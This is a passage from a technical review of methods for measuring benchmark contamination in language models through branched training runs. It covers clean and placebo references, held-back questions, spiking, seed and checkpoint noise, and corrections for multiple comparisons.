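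A branch trained on new machines may therefore differ from the published final model even if its data are unchanged. Running a clean continuation on the same machines removes most of this problem but takes C × (1 − f) more computation for each branch point. In the translation study, clean continuations from all three branch points would have added 1.2 runs' worth of computation per model size and reduced the saving to 49.5%, counting the baseline.

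### Errors in a shared baseline

A fault in a shared baseline affects every branch, whereas a fault in a separate training run affects only one result. Subtracting the clean score removes the fault's effect only if the fault changes the clean and contaminated models' scores equally. For example, test items that the search missed would tend to make the effect of contamination look too small in every branch.

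A public baseline can also be mislabeled. Lesci and colleagues left the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model out of their results because its checkpoints did not seem to match the recorded data order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) later tested the model that was supposed to have trained on deduplicated text. It found no link with the order of that text (p = 0.91, where p is the probability of a match at least that strong by chance) but very strong evidence of a link with the order of the ordinary text (p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰). The attempt to reproduce the model also came consistently closer to the published weights when it used the ordinary text. Its author calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive.

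Anyone who branched from this model using the deduplicated batches would probably have changed all of the background text at the branch point without knowing it. A clean continuation on the same batches would have the same change, so the branches could still be compared with each other. But comparing a branch with the published final model would mix the effect of the intervention with the effect of the new text.

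The same author found faulty files in three of the five public releases of the 2.8-billion-parameter models. In one release, every checkpoint was a copy of the final model from an earlier release, so a branch from any supposed midpoint would have started from a finished model. EleutherAI, which developed Pythia, has begun to repair the files.

A short test run can catch many such faults before they affect every branch. The researcher retrains the model from one published checkpoint to the next on unchanged data, then compares the result with the published later checkpoint. Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so this test takes about 0.7% of the compute of a full run.

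## What must the clean reference share with the branches?

A branch and its clean reference should differ only in the text the researchers want to study. Any other difference between the two runs becomes part of the measured effect, and researchers can't detect it from the scores alone.

| The two runs should share | Possible false effect of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Chance differences from earlier training look like an effect of the new text. |
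| Optimizer state | The run with an empty state begins with noisy updates, so its text seems to do harm. |
| Learning-rate schedule | The run that is further down its schedule scores higher, whatever text it received. |
| Number of steps | Gains from ordinary training look like gains from the test items. |
| Number of tokens | The same happens if one run has larger batches or longer sequences. |
| Background text and its order | One run has recently trained on documents that happen to help with the test. |

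A difference in schedule can also change the effect, because a model tends to learn more from a test item at a high learning rate than at a low one. Researchers who have to restart the schedule should restart it in the clean run as well. This makes the comparison fair, but the result applies to the new schedule rather than the original.

The background text can match very closely. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters from scratch instead of branching. The standard model in each pair trained on ordinary English text. The perturbed model trained in the same way, but its text also contained book passages, biographies and test questions. The team spliced each of these between two documents in an existing training sequence and cut the sequence back to its original length, so the two models saw nearly the same text in the same order.

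### The untouched checkpoint as a reference

The checkpoint where the branches start is a poor reference, even though it needs no extra training and comes before any of the injected items. A branch that leaves the baseline at 30% of the run trains through the other 70% before the final test, so subtracting the checkpoint's score would give the effect of the injected items plus the effect of all that ordinary training.

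Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured both parts in a fine-tuning experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 ordinary instruction examples, and separately on a version of the same set in which 500 rewritten questions from MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, replaced 500 ordinary examples. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated model scored 13.2 percentage points above the clean one on the original questions. The clean model had itself gained 5.0 points since the start, so comparing the contaminated model with the starting model would have made the effect look like 18.2 points.

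Further training can also lower a score. When the team repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, the clean model's accuracy on MuSR questions that neither model had seen fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. The contaminated model finished 11.4 points ahead of the clean one, but only 5.0 points ahead of the clean model's score after five passes.

### What the test items replace

Test items usually replace ordinary text in the branch's training data, so the experiment measures the effect of that swap, which is slightly different from the effect of adding the items. If the replaced text would have helped with the test, the result understates what the items contributed.

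This displacement is usually tiny in pre-training. In the Hubble models, the insertions made up 0.08% of the 100-billion-token training set and 0.016% of the 500-billion-token one. Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability in the perturbed models. Displacement matters more in small experiments such as the fine-tuning study, where the MuSR questions replaced 5% of the examples.

The type of text replaced can matter as well as the amount. Kocyigit and colleagues set a limit on replacements, but this kept the share of parallel text only roughly constant. Most of the replaced examples were not parallel text, so the full-pair branches still trained on slightly more translation data than the clean model.

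The alternative is to add the test items and keep all the ordinary text. The branch then trains on more tokens, so it needs either extra steps or larger batches. Extra steps move later batches to different points on the schedule, while larger batches change the updates wherever the items appear. Researchers could match the token counts by giving the clean branch the same amount of extra ordinary text, but this again compares test items with ordinary text, as the simpler replacement design does.

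### Placebo branches

Test items resemble the test in subject and format, and ordinary web text usually does not. A contaminated branch may therefore improve because it has practised the task, even if it remembers none of the items. A placebo branch measures this. It receives similar text without the test items, in the same amount, format and position, and with the same number of copies. The total effect then splits into two parts:

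contaminated − clean = (contaminated − placebo) + (placebo − clean)

The first difference on the right is the effect of having the actual test items rather than similar text, and the second is the effect of practice.

*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* reports an early experiment of this kind. The researchers divided each dataset into equal training, in-domain and test parts. They continued pre-training GPT-2 Large on either the test part or the in-domain part, then fine-tuned it on the training part. A baseline model received only the fine-tuning. They ran each condition with three shuffles of the data and averaged the results.

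In summarization, the in-domain text often helped as much as the test data. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the baseline scored 27.22 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human one. The model trained on the test part scored 29.84, and the model trained on the in-domain part scored 29.81. Without the model trained on in-domain text, the whole 2.6-point gain would have looked like an effect of contamination.

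The same control can explain a loss. On XSum, a set of news articles with very short summaries, training on the test summaries without their articles lowered the score from 26.28 to 24.50. Training on in-domain summaries without articles lowered it about as much, to 24.31. The loss therefore came from the kind of text and had little to do with the test items.

For question answering, the test data tended to help more than the in-domain data, so the summarization result does not hold for every task. The experiment was also unlikely to reveal large effects of memorization, because GPT-2 Large is a small model and every contaminated model was then fine-tuned on the training part. That fine-tuning taught them all the task and probably narrowed the differences between them.

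Spiesberger and colleagues tried a similar control with Olmo 3. They fine-tuned the model on exact copies of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. For the placebo, they used the texts in Olmo 3's training data that were closest to the benchmark questions without being duplicates. They measured closeness with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The table gives accuracy in per cent for MuSR, ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MBPP (short Python programming tasks).

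| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Placebo | Half used in training | Held-back half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 68.6 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 22.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 48.8 | 63.0 | 48.8 |

The team concludes that similar topics alone do not explain the gains. The MuSR result is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the training data contained no puzzles like those in MuSR. The closest texts scored only about 0.4 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Newly written puzzles of the same kind would have been a better placebo.

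A placebo can also have an effect of its own. The placebo for ZebraLogic was the texts closest to it, mostly much easier puzzles, and training on them cut accuracy by 14 points. Training on copies of the test raised accuracy by 11.5 points over the starting model but by 25.5 points over the placebo, and most of that larger gap came from the damage done by the easy puzzles.

The test questions in this experiment also came with step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the team found that a better teacher increased the gains. Part of the improvement therefore came from the reasoning rather than from the leaked questions. To remove that part from the comparison, a placebo would need solutions of equal quality.

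### Subtracting the gain on an unseen test

Kocyigit and colleagues used a second test, the unseen WMT 2024 set, instead of placebo branches. As with GSM8K and its altered version, GSMPlus, the estimate of inflation is the difference between the contaminated model's two leads over the clean one:

inflation = gain on the leaked test − gain on the unseen test

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences.

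For the 8-billion-parameter model translating English to German, with full pairs late in training, the clean model scored 30.95 BLEU on WMT 2023 and 24.01 on WMT 2024. With 100 copies, the contaminated model scored 47.55 and 26.14. The gains are 16.60 and 2.13, which leaves 14.47 points of inflation. The same calculation for each number of copies gives:

| Copies | Gain on WMT 2023 (leaked) | Gain on WMT 2024 (unseen) | Inflation |
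|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.39 | 1.12 | 2.27 |
| 10 | 9.69 | 1.86 | 7.83 |
| 100 | 16.60 | 2.13 | 14.47 |

The gain on the unseen test levelled off after ten copies, while inflation kept growing. By this estimate, real learning made up a third of the gain from one copy and an eighth of the gain from a hundred. From one copy, the smaller model gained 1.66 points on the leaked test and 1.04 on the unseen test, so most of its improvement was learning.

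These estimates assume that a real improvement raises both scores by the same number of points. That is uncertain here, because the clean model scored 7 points lower on the 2024 test. If real learning instead raises both scores by the same percentage, the 2.13-point gain on WMT 2024, an increase of 8.9%, would correspond to 2.75 points on WMT 2023. Inflation would then be 13.85 points rather than 14.47 with 100 copies, and 1.95 rather than 2.27 with one copy. The choice of assumption changes little in this example, but it can matter more when the clean model's scores on the two tests are further apart.

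The subtraction can give a meaningless result, as it does for English to Japanese. The clean larger model scored 4.97 BLEU on the 2023 test and 17.60 on the 2024 test. After one late copy of the full pairs, its score fell by 0.18 on the leaked test and rose by 2.29 on the unseen one. The formula therefore gives an inflation of −2.47, which makes no sense as an effect of memorization. Kocyigit and colleagues warn that equal changes in BLEU do not represent equal changes in quality at different points on the scale, and they leave this language pair out of their comparison of the two years.

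Another assumption is that the leaked items help with the unseen test only by making the model a better translator. Tests from consecutive years may share names, news stories or a style of writing. If familiarity with these raised the 2024 score, the subtraction would remove that gain as if it were real learning, and the estimate of inflation would be too low.

Chance affects the result more than it affects a simple difference, because the formula uses four scores rather than two. One way to check the size of this effect is to apply the formula to the branch that saw only the English source sentences. With one copy, that branch gained 1.00 points on WMT 2023 and 0.01 on WMT 2024, so the formula gives 0.99 points of inflation, even though this kind of leak had no consistent effect in the study as a whole. An error of about a point would be small compared with the estimate of 14.47 but large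 compared with the estimate of 2.27.

The second test takes far less compute than a placebo branch because it requires no further training. The advantage of a placebo branch is that it uses the same test for every model, so it does not matter how scores on two different tests relate to each other. An experiment could use both.

### Holding back part of the benchmark

Researchers can also compare injected questions with held-back ones from the same benchmark. Choosing which questions to inject at random makes the two groups equally difficult on average. Researchers can also test several doses in one model by repeating some questions more often than others. For the Hubble models, Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, or used fewer levels for small datasets.

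Bordt and Pawelczyk drew questions from seven benchmarks. They held back 10,000 and inserted 8,000 questions 4 times each, 5,000 questions 12 times, 2,000 questions 36 times and another 2,000 questions 144 times. Groups of this size still differ somewhat in difficulty. If a model answers half of all questions correctly, its score on a group of 2,000 can easily be up to about 2.4 points above or below its score on the held-back questions by chance alone. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect one of their results came from a systematic difference between the groups rather than from contamination.

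A clean model solves this problem. If it scores 2 points higher on one group than on the other, the researchers can subtract those 2 points from the contaminated model's result. Using both controls therefore works better than using either alone, and the Hubble pairs allow this.

A more serious problem arises if training on the injected questions also improves the model's answers to the held-back ones. Bordt and colleagues removed near-duplicates for this reason, but training on one question can also improve answers to another that only follows the same pattern.

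The MuSR results above are an extreme case. After training on one half of the benchmark, Olmo 3 scored 87.9% on that half and 87.3% on the other. A researcher who compared only the two halves would have concluded from the 0.6-point difference that the leak hardly mattered, although both scores had risen by more than 21 points. The comparison would have worked much better for MBPP, where the halves differed by 14.2 points and the full gain on the leaked half was 16.6.

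These figures use the starting model as the reference, but Spiesberger and colleagues found the same problem when they used a clean continuation. They trained the contaminated model on four rewritten versions of each question in one half of MuSR and held back the other half. After ten passes, its lead over the clean model was smaller on the held-back half, but still two thirds of its lead on the other half for Olmo 3 and about three quarters for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Training on exact copies also helped the two Qwen models with held-back questions, but Olmo 3 scored almost the same on them as its clean counterpart (51.2% against 51.0%).

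The Hubble results are more reassuring for experiments in pre-training. Wei and colleagues compared each perturbed model with its standard counterpart on questions that never appeared in the perturbed training data. The perturbed model usually did no better, though it made small gains on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and in some settings on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

On WinoGrande, the perturbed models did worse on held-back questions. This benchmark consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers, and the researchers inserted at most one sentence from each pair. The perturbed models were less accurate on the twin of an inserted sentence than on unrelated unseen sentences, probably because they gave the memorized answer. When this happens, comparing inserted with held-back questions overstates the gain, because the difference includes the drop in accuracy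 on the held-back ones.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. In Hubble, the questions made up less than a thousandth of a long pre-training run, and the model saw each with only its answer. The fine-tuning study used a much higher concentration of questions and included step-by-step reasoning that could apply to others. Wei and colleagues suggest that a few test examples in pre-training are not enough for a model to learn the general task. If so, holding back questions is a reasonable control for contamination scattered through pre-training, but a poor one for fine-tuning. In either case, testing a clean model on the held-back questions shows whether contamination changed the scores on them.

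Researchers also disagree about what a gain on held-back questions means. Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalization if it doesn't extend to related benchmarks, and regard it as a distortion of the score. Their evidence for this is weak on MuSR, because the model's score on the related test was close to guessing before and after. Rewritten MBPP questions did raise accuracy on another programming test, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The study described next treats any gain on other questions as ordinary generalization that needs no correction.

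### Spiking the training data

Developers of a finished model often have no clean counterpart to compare it with. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers prepare for this by deliberately inserting some test items into the training data at known, random rates. These items show what the model's output looks like when it has trained on a question, which helps developers find and correct for accidental leaks.

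The method begins with a score for how familiar each question seems to the model, based on the probabilities that the model assigns to its words. The developers know which of the spiked and held-back items were in the training data, so they can fit a simple curve that turns the familiarity score into a probability of contamination. They then give less weight to questions that the model has probably seen. If yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and pᵢ is the probability that question i was in the training data, the corrected accuracy is

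Σ(1 − pᵢ)yᵢ / Σ(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose a model answers two of four questions correctly. It has seen one of these two with probability 0.9, and each of the other three questions with probability 0.1. The correction lowers its accuracy from 50% to 1.0/2.8, or about 36%.

This works if the leaked questions are typical of the test. If they are mostly hard, removing them leaves an easier test and the corrected score is too high. The researchers therefore also tried a combined method, which estimates whether the model would have answered a leaked question correctly without having seen it. They used another language model's confidence in the right answer to estimate how hard the question is.

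They tested both methods with the 8-billion-parameter Hubble pair trained on 500 billion tokens. In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew a test of 500 questions, 30% of them contaminated, and estimated the standard model's accuracy from the perturbed model's answers. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the typical uncorrected error was 13.1 points when random questions were heavily contaminated. Reweighting reduced the error to 6.4 points, and the combined method to 1.8. With only one copy of each leaked question, the uncorrected error was 1.8 points, and the combined method increased it slightly.

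The results were worse when the leak depended on question difficulty. When the contaminated questions were hard, the uncorrected error was 29.2 points, and the combined method reduced it to 15.4. When they were easy, the uncorrected error was 0.5 points, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway, but the combined method increased it to 11.2. A developer who doesn't know which kind of leak has occurred could therefore make the score less accurate by correcting it.

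Spiking requires little data. Ten items were enough to fit the curve for reweighting, and a curve fitted on Wikipedia passages often worked for test questions too. But estimating how the model would have done without the leak took several hundred items. The simulation was easier than a real case because it used the standard model's answers for all the uncontaminated questions, so chance differences between the two models on those questions could not affect the results. The simulation also covered only exact copies.

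In a branching experiment, the matched clean continuation directly gives what these methods are meant to estimate, so spiking is most useful for the released model. The simulations still show why injected questions should be a random sample. Injecting only the easy half of a benchmark would show much less inflation than injecting only the hard half.

### When the baseline has already seen the test

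If the baseline has trained on some of the test items, so has the clean branch, and the comparison measures only the effect of further exposure, which is usually smaller than that of a first exposure. In the translation study, ten late copies of the full pairs raised the larger model's score by 8 points on average. If the clean model had already seen one copy, nine more would have appeared to add only about 6.

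Spiesberger and colleagues found a case of this in their own experiment. The data for a late stage of Olmo 3's training contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test questions. The model had therefore already been trained on many of the questions they held back, which makes the ZebraLogic figures above hard to interpret. The developers of Olmo 3 have since fixed the error.

A search for matching text can find such cases, but it can miss a paraphrase that shares no long run of tokens with the original. Singh and colleagues found that a search misses even copied text when it requires runs longer than eight tokens or ignores text that occurs only rarely. Loosening these settings helps find partial copies, but not fully reworded questions.

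One MBPP task, for example, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does the same thing with different variable names and a different algorithm. Spiesberger and colleagues call such a pair semantic duplicates. To find them, they computed embeddings for all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data, about 260 GB of text in total, and then asked a language model to judge the closest matches. They found semantic duplicates of every MBPP task and of 75.9% of the competitive programming problems in CodeForces. No standard decontamination method removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. Olmo 3's own pipeline removed 5.83% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10% of the MBPP duplicates.

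Under this broad definition, a training example counts as contamination if it states the same task or a more general one, or if it supplies the key idea for the solution. Flattening a list is a common exercise that any large collection of code is likely to include, so it is debatable whether such examples are contamination or an ordinary part of learning to program. Either way, the clean model in a branching experiment has already had some of the help that the injected items would provide, so their measured effect may be smaller.

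Researchers can reduce this problem by using questions newer than the training text. Wei and colleagues therefore also inserted two test sets, ELLie and MUNCH, that appeared after Hubble's training data cut-off.

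## How much of a difference between branches is chance?

Two branches can finish with different scores even if the change to the data had no effect. To interpret a gap between a contaminated branch and the clean reference, we need to know how large a gap chance alone would produce.

### Why identical branches drift apart

The order of the training data is one cause of chance differences between branches. Each batch moves the weights in a slightly different direction, and the next gradient depends on the resulting weights. Two copies of a model that train on the same text in different orders therefore end up with different weights.

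Copies that receive the same batches in the same order can still end up with different weights because of rounding. A computer stores each number to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition. It calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101, because it rounds 100.8 up. GPUs divide large sums among many processors and may combine the partial results in a different order each time. The resulting differences are tiny, but later training steps can enlarge them.

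Frankle and colleagues used their copied image-recognition networks to measure the effect of data order. After training two copies to the end with different data orders and different random alterations to the images, they built a series of networks with weights between those of the two:

W = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are the final weights of the copies, and α runs from 0 to 1. If the error stays flat along this line, the copies are in the same region of low error, but if it rises in the middle, a barrier separates them. When the copies started from random weights, all but the smallest network had a barrier, where the error peaked at the level of random guessing. The barrier disappeared if the copies separated later, after 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small network, and after 20% for the larger ResNet-50.

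Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which might have explained the result. So the team repeated the test on two of the smaller networks and trained every pair of copies for a full-length run after the split. The barriers were just as small as before.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how small a change can separate two copies of a network. They slightly changed the weights of one copy, then trained both with identical batches and random choices. At the start of training, changing a single weight of ResNet-20 was enough to create a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through the run. Halfway through, a change created a barrier only if it was about 10% as large as the initial random weights.

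These results suggest that branches leaving the baseline at 30% or later should be fairly stable, but language models follow the pattern less closely. Kwok and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pre-training steps, and the models with the most pre-training had the largest barriers on two of the five tasks. Even without a barrier between them, two models can still give different answers to individual questions.

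### Some checkpoints are more sensitive than others

In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how branches differ in their individual answers. They trained a 77-million-parameter language model for 5,000 steps. At ten checkpoints, they changed either the weights or one of Adam's running averages by about one part in 100,000, then continued training the changed and unchanged copies on the same batches.

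Only 200 steps after a change to the weights at step 2,000, the copies differed on the most likely next token at 35.7% of positions. They also gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions. The model was much more stable at step 4,000. Copies that separated at that step differed on 1 to 1.5% of tokens after 1,000 steps, compared with about 27% for copies from step 2,000.

Most of this did not show in the average scores. On 200 questions from PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two possible answers per question, the copies from step 2,000 differed on 28 answers. Both still scored 56.0%, because 14 answers had changed from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the two scores would typically have differed by about √28, or 5.3 questions, which is 2.6 percentage points, so the exact tie was partly luck.

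Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more seeds. In every run, the response at the sensitive checkpoint was 11 to 46 times as large as at the stable one, though these checkpoints came at different steps in each run. The learning rate explains much of the variation between checkpoints. Across the ten checkpoints of the main run, it correlated at 0.98 with how far the copies' updates had separated after 200 steps. Branches that start late, when the learning rate is low, should therefore be less noisy than early ones.

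The effects were smaller in a continuation of the 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Small changes to the saved state altered 2.3% of the top tokens after 1,000 steps and moved benchmark accuracy by less than 0.75 points on average. In a comparison using a different optimizer, such changes altered at most 1.9% of the top tokens, while giving one copy different batches altered 8.7%. Keeping the background batches the same, as in a matched clean continuation, therefore removes much of the chance variation but not all of it.

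Even on perfectly repeatable hardware, some of the difference between branches would be due to chance, because the test items themselves disturb the training. As soon as a branch trains on its first test item, its weights differ from the clean model's. Later steps can amplify this difference in ways unrelated to the item's content, and a cake recipe in the same place would also have changed the branch's training slightly. To measure this kind of noise, researchers have to repeat a condition while varying something that shouldn't matter, such as which batches receive the test items or which ordinary documents the items replace.

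### How much noise does a shared start remove?

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared branches with fully independent runs. They trained small models that read text one byte at a time, and branched from them after 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5% of training. Each branch trained on the remaining data in a new order. The independent runs had different initial weights and a different data order from the start.

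They measured disagreement by pooling the predictions of two models, which lowers the loss if the models differ. The disagreement is the average loss of the two models minus the loss of the pooled prediction, so it is zero for two models that always agree. Let b be the amount of training before the branch point, T the total, and R the disagreement between branches as a share of the disagreement between independent runs. The results roughly followed the formula

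1 − R ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

The table applies this to the three branch points in the translation study. This kind of disagreement behaves roughly like a variance, so the last column gives the square root, which shows how a standard error would change if the noise in scores shrank in the same proportion.

| Branch point | Disagreement kept | Standard error kept |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 71% |
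| 60% | 32% | 56% |
| 90% | 18% | 43% |

By this estimate, branching at 30% halves the variance but reduces the standard error by only 29%. This supports Kocyigit and colleagues' claim that branching reduces variance, but also suggests that early branches are still quite noisy.

The formula is a rough guide at best for a model with 8 billion parameters. The largest model in the experiment had only 170 million, and each size had only one pair of independent runs. Larger models also seemed to keep more of the disagreement. At the 62.5% branch point, the share kept rose from 25% for a model with 2.7 million parameters to 38% for the largest.

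The figure for 90% lies outside the measured range. It is probably too high, because the formula would still leave 14% of the disagreement at 100%, when the two copies have no training left and are identical. Reshuffling the data may also have made the branches differ more than matched continuations would. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement about the next byte of text, and benchmark scores may behave differently.

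### Three kinds of uncertainty

Noise between branches is only one reason a measured effect might be wrong. The result could also depend on the particular test questions or baseline run, and each problem needs a different remedy.

A test contains a limited number of questions, and another set of the same kind would give a slightly different score. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of the score is

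√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is 1.6 percentage points for a model that gets half of 1,000 questions right. When two models answer the same questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right contribute to the difference. In the PIQA example, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points, but it would be 5.0 if the models had answered separate sets of 200 questions. BLEU has no simple formula for its standard error, but researchers can resample the test sentences many times and see how much the score varies.

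A larger test reduces this uncertainty but can't show how much the results would change if we trained the models again with different seeds. Error bars can therefore be too narrow if they leave out variation between seeds, as they do in Kocyigit and Yildirim's post-training study.

To separate the other two kinds, we can write the score of a branch as

y = run effect + intervention effect + interaction + noise

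The run effect is how good the baseline happens to be, and the intervention effect is the effect of the changed data averaged over all the baseline runs the researchers might have trained. The interaction is how much the effect in this run differs from that average. For example, a baseline that learned German unusually well might gain less from training on German test items than other baselines. The noise is everything that varies between repeated branches from the same checkpoint.

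Subtracting the score of a clean branch from the same run removes the run effect. The interaction stays, because it belongs to this combination of run and intervention. Suppose researchers train m baseline runs and start n pairs of branches from each, with one contaminated and one clean branch per pair. If v is the variance of the interaction and s² the variance of the noise in each branch, and the noise is independent between branches, the estimated effect has the variance

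v/m + 2s²/(mn)

Adding branches increases n, which shrinks the second term, but only more baseline runs shrink the first. In the table below, v and s² are both 1, and all branches start halfway through training.

| Design | Standard error | Full runs of computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 baseline, 1 pair | 1.73 | 1.5 |
| 1 baseline, 10 pairs | 1.10 | 10.5 |
| 1 baseline, 100 pairs | 1.01 | 100.5 |
| 10 baselines, 1 pair each | 0.55 | 15 |

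With one baseline, the standard error cannot fall below 1, however many branches the researchers add. Using ten baselines with one pair each takes less than one and a half times as much computation as using ten pairs from one baseline, and it halves the standard error. These numbers are invented. Extra baselines help less if the interaction is small, but researchers cannot tell whether it is small from a single baseline.

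Kocyigit and colleagues say they would ideally have repeated every condition in their translation study with several seeds and data orders, but lacked the resources. Full pairs inflated the scores of both models, so this finding probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one set of weights. The exact sizes of the effects are less certain.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of the noise between branches. Three late branches of the larger model trained on only the source sentences, in English or another language, with 1, 10 and 100 copies respectively. The number of copies made no consistent difference, so we can treat the three as approximate repeats of one condition. The standard deviation of their scores within a language pair averages about 0.4 BLEU across all 13 pairs. Chance alone would then typically make two branches differ by about 0.6 BLEU, and by more than 1.2 about one time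 in twenty.

Most gains from full pairs are far larger than this, but a difference of half a point in one language pair could easily be noise. The estimate applies only to late branches, since early branches have more time to drift apart. It may be somewhat low even for late branches, because the clean model's scores were further from the average of the three branches than noise of this size would predict.

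### Variation between checkpoints

A score can also depend on exactly when training stops. Kocyigit and colleagues noticed that results for individual language pairs went up and down between checkpoints, which made single final scores harder to interpret, so they based their conclusions on averages and general trends.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) evaluated the last 30 checkpoints of a model with 1 billion parameters. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied by up to 1.7 percentage points between checkpoints. A one-point effect on this test could therefore appear or disappear depending on which checkpoint the researchers used.

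The team also trained ten models that differed in their initial weights and ten that differed in their data order. The benchmarks that varied most between late checkpoints also tended to vary most between runs. Checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the variation in seed noise across benchmarks and 86% of the variation in data-order noise. Researchers with only one run can therefore use its last few checkpoints to see which benchmarks are likely to be unreliable, but not to estimate the interaction, since all the checkpoints come from the same run.

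Averaging the scores of several checkpoints reduces the noise a little. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better larger model. On the average of 30 benchmarks, the predictions were right 68.9% of the time using only final checkpoints, and 71.3% when scores were averaged across checkpoints for both the small and the larger models. In a contamination experiment, researchers can subtract the clean score from the contaminated one at each checkpoint and then average the differences. They should average over a short period, because the effect of the test items may still be fading and a longer average would mix its early and late stages. Neighbouring checkpoints share almost all of their training, so thirty of them contain much less information than thirty separate branches.

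A smoother measure can help more. Researchers can record the probability that the model gives to the correct answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong. Heineman and colleagues converted this probability to bits per byte of answer text. They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio, the spread of scores between different models relative to the variation between checkpoints of one model. For 1-billion-parameter models, the new measure raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP.

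This measure can detect a model's growing familiarity with a test answer before its accuracy changes. Familiarity isn't the same as an inflated score, so an experiment on inflated scores still has to include the scores.

### Many branches, one clean score

Comparing every branch with the same clean model saves computation but makes the results correlated. If each condition has one run with noise variance s², the difference between a contaminated model's score and the clean model's score has variance 2s². Half of that variance comes from the clean model's score, which every comparison shares, so any two differences have a correlation of 0.5.

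Because every intervention is compared with the same clean model, consistent patterns are less convincing than they appear. If six interventions have no effect, the clean model is equally likely to rank anywhere among the seven scores. It therefore has a 1/7 (14%) chance of ranking first, which would make all six interventions seem harmful. With six independent comparisons, this would happen only 1.6% of the time.

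The low English-to-Russian scores of five of the six one-sided branches are weak evidence of harm, because all six are compared with the same clean score. At least five of the six would fall below it 29% of the time by chance, compared with 11% if the comparisons were independent.

The remedy is to repeat the clean condition more often than the others. With n₀ clean runs and n runs for each of K interventions, each comparison has the variance

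s²(1/n₀ + 1/n)

One more clean run reduces this by about s²/n₀². One more run of every intervention reduces it by about s²/n², but requires K runs, so the reduction per run is s²/(Kn²). Computation is best divided when the two reductions per run are equal, which gives

n₀ = n√K

For 42 interventions with one run each, the suggested number of clean runs is √42, or about 6.5. Adding five clean runs, for a total of six, reduces the variance of each comparison from 2s² to 1.17s² and the standard error by 24%. It also lowers the correlation between comparisons from 0.5 to 0.14. Repeating all 42 interventions once would take 42 extra runs and reduce the standard error by only 13%.

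The calculation assumes that all runs take the same amount of computation and that one group of clean runs can be used for every comparison. In a branching experiment, though, each branch point needs its own clean continuations. The main grid of the translation study had 18 branches from the 30% mark and nine each from 60% and 90%. Under the rule, these points would need about four, three and three clean continuations, respectively. Together, the clean continuations would take as much computation as 4.3 full runs, a quarter of what the 36 contaminated branches used. They would also have to differ in some harmless way, such as the order of the later batches, because exact repeats would leave out most of the noise.

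Testing many interventions also creates more chances for a false positive. If 42 interventions all have no effect, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will flag about two of them on average. Because all the interventions are compared with the same clean score, these false positives tend to come in groups.

The statistician Charles Dunnett published a standard test for comparisons with one control group in 1955. For each intervention, it divides the difference from the clean average by the standard error:

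t = (ȳᵢ − ȳ₀) / (s√(1/n + 1/n₀))

Here ȳᵢ is the average score for intervention i and ȳ₀ is the clean average. Dunnett's test then compares each t with a single threshold, set so that if none of the interventions has an effect, there is a 5% chance that any t will exceed it in either direction. The threshold accounts for all the comparisons sharing the same clean average.

For one comparison with a well-measured s, the usual threshold is 1.96. For 42 interventions with equal numbers of runs, Dunnett's threshold is about 3.1. The simpler Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons and ignores the correlation between them, gives 3.2. With the rough noise estimate of 0.4 BLEU and one run per condition, a difference in a single language pair would have to exceed about 1.8 points to pass Dunnett's test.

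The test requires an estimate of s from repeated runs, which the translation study doesn't have. It also assumes that all conditions are equally noisy, which may be false if a large dose makes training less predictable. It can't correct for the interaction with the baseline, so an intervention that passes may still have a different effect in another run.

### Pairing branches by seed

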